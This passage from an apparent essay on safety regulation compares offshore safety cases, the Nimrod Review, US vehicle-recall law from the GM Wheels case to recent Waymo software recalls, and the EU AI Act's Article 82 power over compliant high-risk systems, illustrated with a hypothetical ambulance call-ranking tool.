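Gas leaks are more common than disasters, so they are a better measure of whether a danger is under control, and Cullen asked the regulator to keep a database of them. In 2018 HSE warned that some operators had come "perilously close to disaster" because of gas releases, according to The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*.

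The evidence on cost is firmer. By the end of 1995, the industry had spent between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion on complying with the regulations, near the bottom of the range HSE had forecast. Workers seemed to think the effort worthwhile. Of 1,102 who filled in a questionnaire, 72% said that compulsory safety cases made them more confident that someone was managing the risks. But more than one in five wrongly thought that HSE wrote the safety cases.

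### The Nimrod Review

The most damaging criticism of safety cases came from military aviation. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance plane based on a 1940s airliner design, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up the plane's safety case for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier.

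The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated, and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades. The safety case was the best chance to find this danger, and a competent one would have found it. But the people who wrote and checked the safety case assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems left many hazards unresolved and gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. An independent adviser, QinetiQ, raised no effective objection. Haddon-Cave thought the whole exercise had become paperwork and box-ticking.

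This is a serious problem for any law that asks a company to show that its product is safe. Someone who sets out to prove safety will tend to look for evidence of safety. A thick document can also be worse than none, because it can reassure people who haven't read it.

Some offshore managers had similarly complained in the 1990s that safety cases had produced a lot of paperwork and no real improvement. HSE replied that operators take more care when they know a regulator will probe their work, and one manager said the regulations had "forced us to go back to first principles". No outside regulator probed the Nimrod's safety case. The ministry was the customer, the operator and in effect the regulator, and it also paid the adviser.

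Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand. He wanted people who know the equipment to write them, and he wanted them renamed "risk cases" so that the writers would start by looking for danger. He also called for an independent authority for military aircraft. His proposals would probably have helped the Nimrod's crew, but an independent regulator is not enough on its own. The oil companies that HSE warned about gas releases in 2018 must have been operating under safety cases that HSE had accepted.

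## Vehicle recalls and the EU AI Act: acting on products that comply

British oil operators have to convince a regulator before they start work. American car makers certify their own vehicles, and the government steps in through recalls after sales begin. Since 1966, a recall has had two possible grounds, only one of which requires a broken rule. The EU's AI Act gives authorities a similar power over some AI systems, but they have had little chance to use it.

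### Two grounds for a recall

Section 30118 of title 49 of the U.S. Code (2015) lists the two grounds separately. A manufacturer must notify owners and fix the problem if one of its vehicles does not meet a federal safety standard, for example because the headlights are too dim. It must do the same if it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect is related to safety. If it does not act, the Secretary of Transportation can order it to.

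The second ground applies even to a car that meets every standard. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 defined safety in terms of harm, as protection against "unreasonable risk of accidents". But it defined a defect circularly, as "any defect in performance, construction, components, or materials". Courts therefore had to work out how the government could prove a defect when nobody had broken a rule.

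### The Wheels case

In the early 1960s General Motors (GM) sold about 200,000 pickup trucks with an optional three-piece wheel. In 1968 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader told the government that one of these wheels had failed and caused an accident with injuries. GM had stopped offering the wheel before Congress passed the 1966 Act, so the wheel could not have violated a standard issued under the Act.

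GM had records of 53 wheel failures and blamed them on owners who overloaded their trucks, especially with campers. In 1969 it offered to replace the wheels on the roughly 50,000 trucks that carried campers or other special bodies. Nader and others sued to make the safety agency look again at the remaining 150,000. In November 1970 the agency found the wheels defective and told GM to notify the owners. GM refused, and the government took it to court with sworn statements from 160 owners, who reported 436 failures. A statistician estimated that the total would have been 1,503 if the government had contacted every owner it knew had reported a failure. Even that would be only about one in 540 of the wheels GM had fitted.

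Judge Leventhal (1975) held in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* that a part is defective if it has "a significant number of failures in normal operation", and that normal operation includes any misuse the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. He rejected the trial judge's view that a large number of failures proved a defect, whatever had caused them. He also rejected GM's proposal to count only failures that occurred within the weight limits in its manual.

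| Whose definition | Wheel breaks within the weight limit | Wheel breaks under a common overload | Wheel breaks at four times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| Trial judge | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Appeals court | Counts | Counts | Does not count |

Leventhal reasoned that Congress had meant to protect careless owners as well as careful ones. GM's own lawyer had told the agency that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". GM had also made overloading easy, because the plate on each truck gave a maximum total weight of 7,500 pounds, while the real limit with these wheels was between 5,500 and 6,700 pounds, depending on the tyres.

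The ruling makes a defect fairly easy to prove. If a part should last as long as the vehicle, the government only has to show a significant number of failures. It does not have to find the engineering fault, because the court presumes that the failures happened in normal use. The manufacturer can then try to prove that they came from abuse or neglect it could not have foreseen. In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia read "significant" as any number that is more than trivial, even if it is a small percentage of the total.

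Leventhal sent the case back to the trial court because some of the owners' statements described heavily overloaded trucks, and GM was entitled to argue that nobody could have expected such loads.

The government found it much harder to prove its case about the brakes on GM's 1980 X-cars. A wheel in pieces has obviously failed, but a car may skid because of its brakes, a wet road or a nervous driver. In *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), the D.C. Circuit contrasted the government's circumstantial evidence with the broken wheels of the earlier case. It held that the government had not shown a defect across the whole class of cars, and GM won.

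### A traffic offence and a flood

Driving software has no parts that can break, but the company that runs it can usually find out what a car detected and how it responded. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has used such information in several recalls, including one that involved traffic offences and another in which it recorded a danger but no offence.

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars slowed or stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on while its stop signals were still showing. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this, but no collisions. It changed the software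 so that getting out of a bus's way no longer took priority over staying still. By 17 November it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles, and it filed the recall on 10 December.

A law-based definition could cover these incidents, because a human who drove past the bus would have committed an offence. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees recalls, opened an investigation, its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) described the problem as "traffic safety violations". But traffic law, which covers how people drive, is separate from the federal standards for how manufacturers build cars. Waymo left blank the space on the recall form for any federal standard that the product breaks, and recalled the software as defective. A recall covers every car with the same software, whereas a traffic ticket deals with one car at one bus stop.

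On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio, Texas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it away, but nobody was hurt, according to The Washington Times (2026). The stated defect is that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" for such water. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. It recalled 3,791 vehicles while it was still developing a permanent fix.

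The report mentions no citation and no vehicle standard. A human who drove into the water might have broken a general rule against careless driving, but nobody had to settle that question before the recall. If risk were defined by whether a human would have broken the law, Waymo's lawyers would have had to settle it first, and they might have concluded that a driver who slowed down had been careful enough.

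One failed wheel would have been weak evidence of a defect in GM's wheels generally, because that wheel might have had a flaw the others did not share. Waymo's cars ran the same driving system, so one car's mistake was much better evidence of what the others would do. Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. Because Waymo started the recall itself, no court had to decide whether one event can be a "significant number" of failures.

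### What a recall achieves when the product is software

Waymo owns all of its cars and can update them remotely, so it sometimes finishes a repair before announcing the recall. In May 2025 it recalled software that had driven cars into gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 collisions, none with injuries. Waymo had replaced the software on its whole fleet more than four months before the recall. The recall was still useful because it put the defect and the promised remedy on a public record that officials can use to check what the company does.

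NHTSA is now making such a check on the school-bus software. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, since most of the known incidents came after Waymo had finished installing it. The school district in Austin, Texas, has documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, is looking into incidents in Austin in January 2026, two months after the update.

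Waymo's cars have had similar trouble on freeways, where they entered closed construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026, in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this partly to software that gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo stopped or restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began to return to freeways on 25 June. Its cars had 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that California then banned the cars from its freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety", and that Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide and issued another recall. There had been no collisions or injuries.

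In these cases, officials could act on a danger before anyone was hurt. But officials can demand a repair even when no one knows how to make it. For the freeway incidents, the most reliable fix so far seems to have been keeping the cars off the freeway.

Waymo has a possible defence that GM did not. It says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers, and its safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before deciding on that recall. *Wheels* suggests that a fleet that prevents more crashes than it causes could still pose an "unreasonable" risk, because Leventhal asked how often the wheels failed, not whether the trucks were safe overall. The defence is stronger against a remedy that would take the cars off the road altogether, since some passengers would then travel with more dangerous human drivers.

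### Article 82 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as tools that rank job applicants or emergency calls. Article 82 deals with a system that meets all of them and is still dangerous. The procedure has four steps:

1. A national market surveillance authority has good reason to think that the system presents a risk, so it evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. This step comes from Article 79, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 79* reproduces.
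2. The authority consults the national body responsible for protecting fundamental rights.
3. If it finds that the system complies but "nevertheless presents a risk", in the words of RGPD's *Article 82*, it must require the company to remove the risk and may set a deadline. The risk can be to health, safety, fundamental rights or "other aspects of public interest protection".
4. The company must correct every affected system on the EU market. The country informs the other member states and the European Commission, which decides whether the measures are justified and can propose others, according to the European Commission's *Article 82*.

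Article 79 uses the meaning of "risk" in general EU product law. Under that law, a product presents a risk if it could harm people's health, safety or other protected interests more than is reasonable and acceptable, given its purpose or its normal or foreseeable use. This is close to the *Wheels* test, which also includes foreseeable misuse and leaves out reasonable risks. But Article 82 would not apply to Waymo's cars, because the EU mostly regulates vehicles under separate laws.

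Article 82 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 82*. Authorities have little to apply it to yet, because they can hardly find that a high-risk system complies with requirements that do not yet apply to it. A week before that date, the EU published Regulation 2026/1744, which changed parts of the AI Act's timetable, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the regulation added bans from 2 December 2026, including on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, but postponed the duties for most stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts, start in August 2028.

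### One ambulance tool, two provisions

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, a reportable "serious incident" must involve an infringement of law only when the harm is to fundamental rights. Article 82 applies when a system presents a risk, even if there has been no infringement or harm.

Suppose that in 2028 an ambulance service uses an AI tool to rank emergency calls. The tool meets every requirement in the Act. But it has learned to treat panic in a caller's voice as a sign of urgency, so calm callers wait longer. The table includes this fault and two others the tool might have.

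| What happens | A serious incident under Article 3(49)? | Can an authority act under Article 82? |
|---|---|---|
| A calm caller having a heart attack waits 40 minutes and dies as a result | Yes | Yes |
| An engineer discovers the problem before anyone is hurt | No | Yes |
| Callers with foreign accents wait three minutes longer, without damage to their health | Only if this infringes EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Probably |
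| Every caller has to repeat their address | No | Probably not, unless the delay is dangerous |

When the engineer discovers the problem, the company has no incident to report, but an authority could already demand a correction. The authority may learn of the problem from the company, because Article 20 separately requires the provider of a high-risk system to inform the authorities if it becomes aware of such a risk.

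The accent case is harder because EU discrimination law protects ethnic origin but doesn't mention accents, and a practice that disadvantages one ethnic group can be lawful if the organisation has a good enough justification. To decide whether there has been a serious incident, the company's lawyers would have to predict how a court would rule on both points, as the landlord's lawyers had to under Colorado's first AI Act. An authority using Article 82 would have to explain why the delay endangers a fundamental right, but would not have to prove an infringement. Its decision would still involve law, since fundamental rights are legal rights.

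The reporting rules also differ by type of incident. Article 73, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, requires an authority that receives a report of a fundamental-rights infringement to pass it to the national bodies that protect those rights. Some companies with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws have to report only these infringements under the AI Act, so their reports under the Act depend entirely on a law-based definition.

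The hiring software turned away the bookkeeper because the résumé said "accounts payable" and the job advertisement said "invoice processing". If the software makes this mistake equally often for everyone, it has probably not caused a serious incident. Under Article 82, an authority could argue that the software endangers the right to work, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. The software company could reply that every imperfect hiring test turns away some capable people. Article 82 sets no limit on how many such mistakes are acceptable.

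### Can a company know when it has done enough?

The bookkeeper's case illustrates the main objection to these powers. A company can pay for tests, write the documents and meet every requirement, and an official can still ask for more. Supporters of law-based definitions would say the company never had fair notice.

American car makers have some reason to complain too. At the time of the *Wheels* case, NHTSA had declined to adopt a rule defining a safety-related defect, saying that each case depended on its facts. The trial judge found against GM using a definition of "defect" that Leventhal later rejected, and ordered the company to pay $100,000 in penalties. GM appealed the penalty separately.

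But US law limits this power. The agency has to hear the manufacturer before it issues an order. If the manufacturer still refuses, the government must prove the defect in a new trial, where the judge does not have to accept the agency's findings. The government can lose, as it did in the X-car case. Parts that simply wear out, such as brake linings, are not defective. Leventhal also held that the word "unreasonable" calls for a "commonsense" balance between safety and cost, so a manufacturer does not have to build a wheel that never breaks.

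The AI Act limits authorities mostly through procedure. A national authority has to evaluate the system and consult another body before it acts, and the Commission reviews the result. The review should help keep the 27 member states from adopting different standards of acceptable risk, but it comes after the authority has made its demand. Article 82 does not yet have a body of decisions like the one American courts have built up since 1975.

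A company can face a recall or an order under Article 82 without having done anything wrong. Both mainly require it to correct the product from then on, so the lack of advance notice matters less than it would for a criminal charge. Repairs can still cost more than a fine, however.

The objection is also weaker for physical dangers than for other harms. Waymo could tell without a federal standard that its cars should not drive into floods, and a recall for a safety defect covers only the risk of accidents and injuries. Article 82 also covers fundamental rights and other public interests, where engineers, officials and judges are much more likely to disagree about what counts as a failure.
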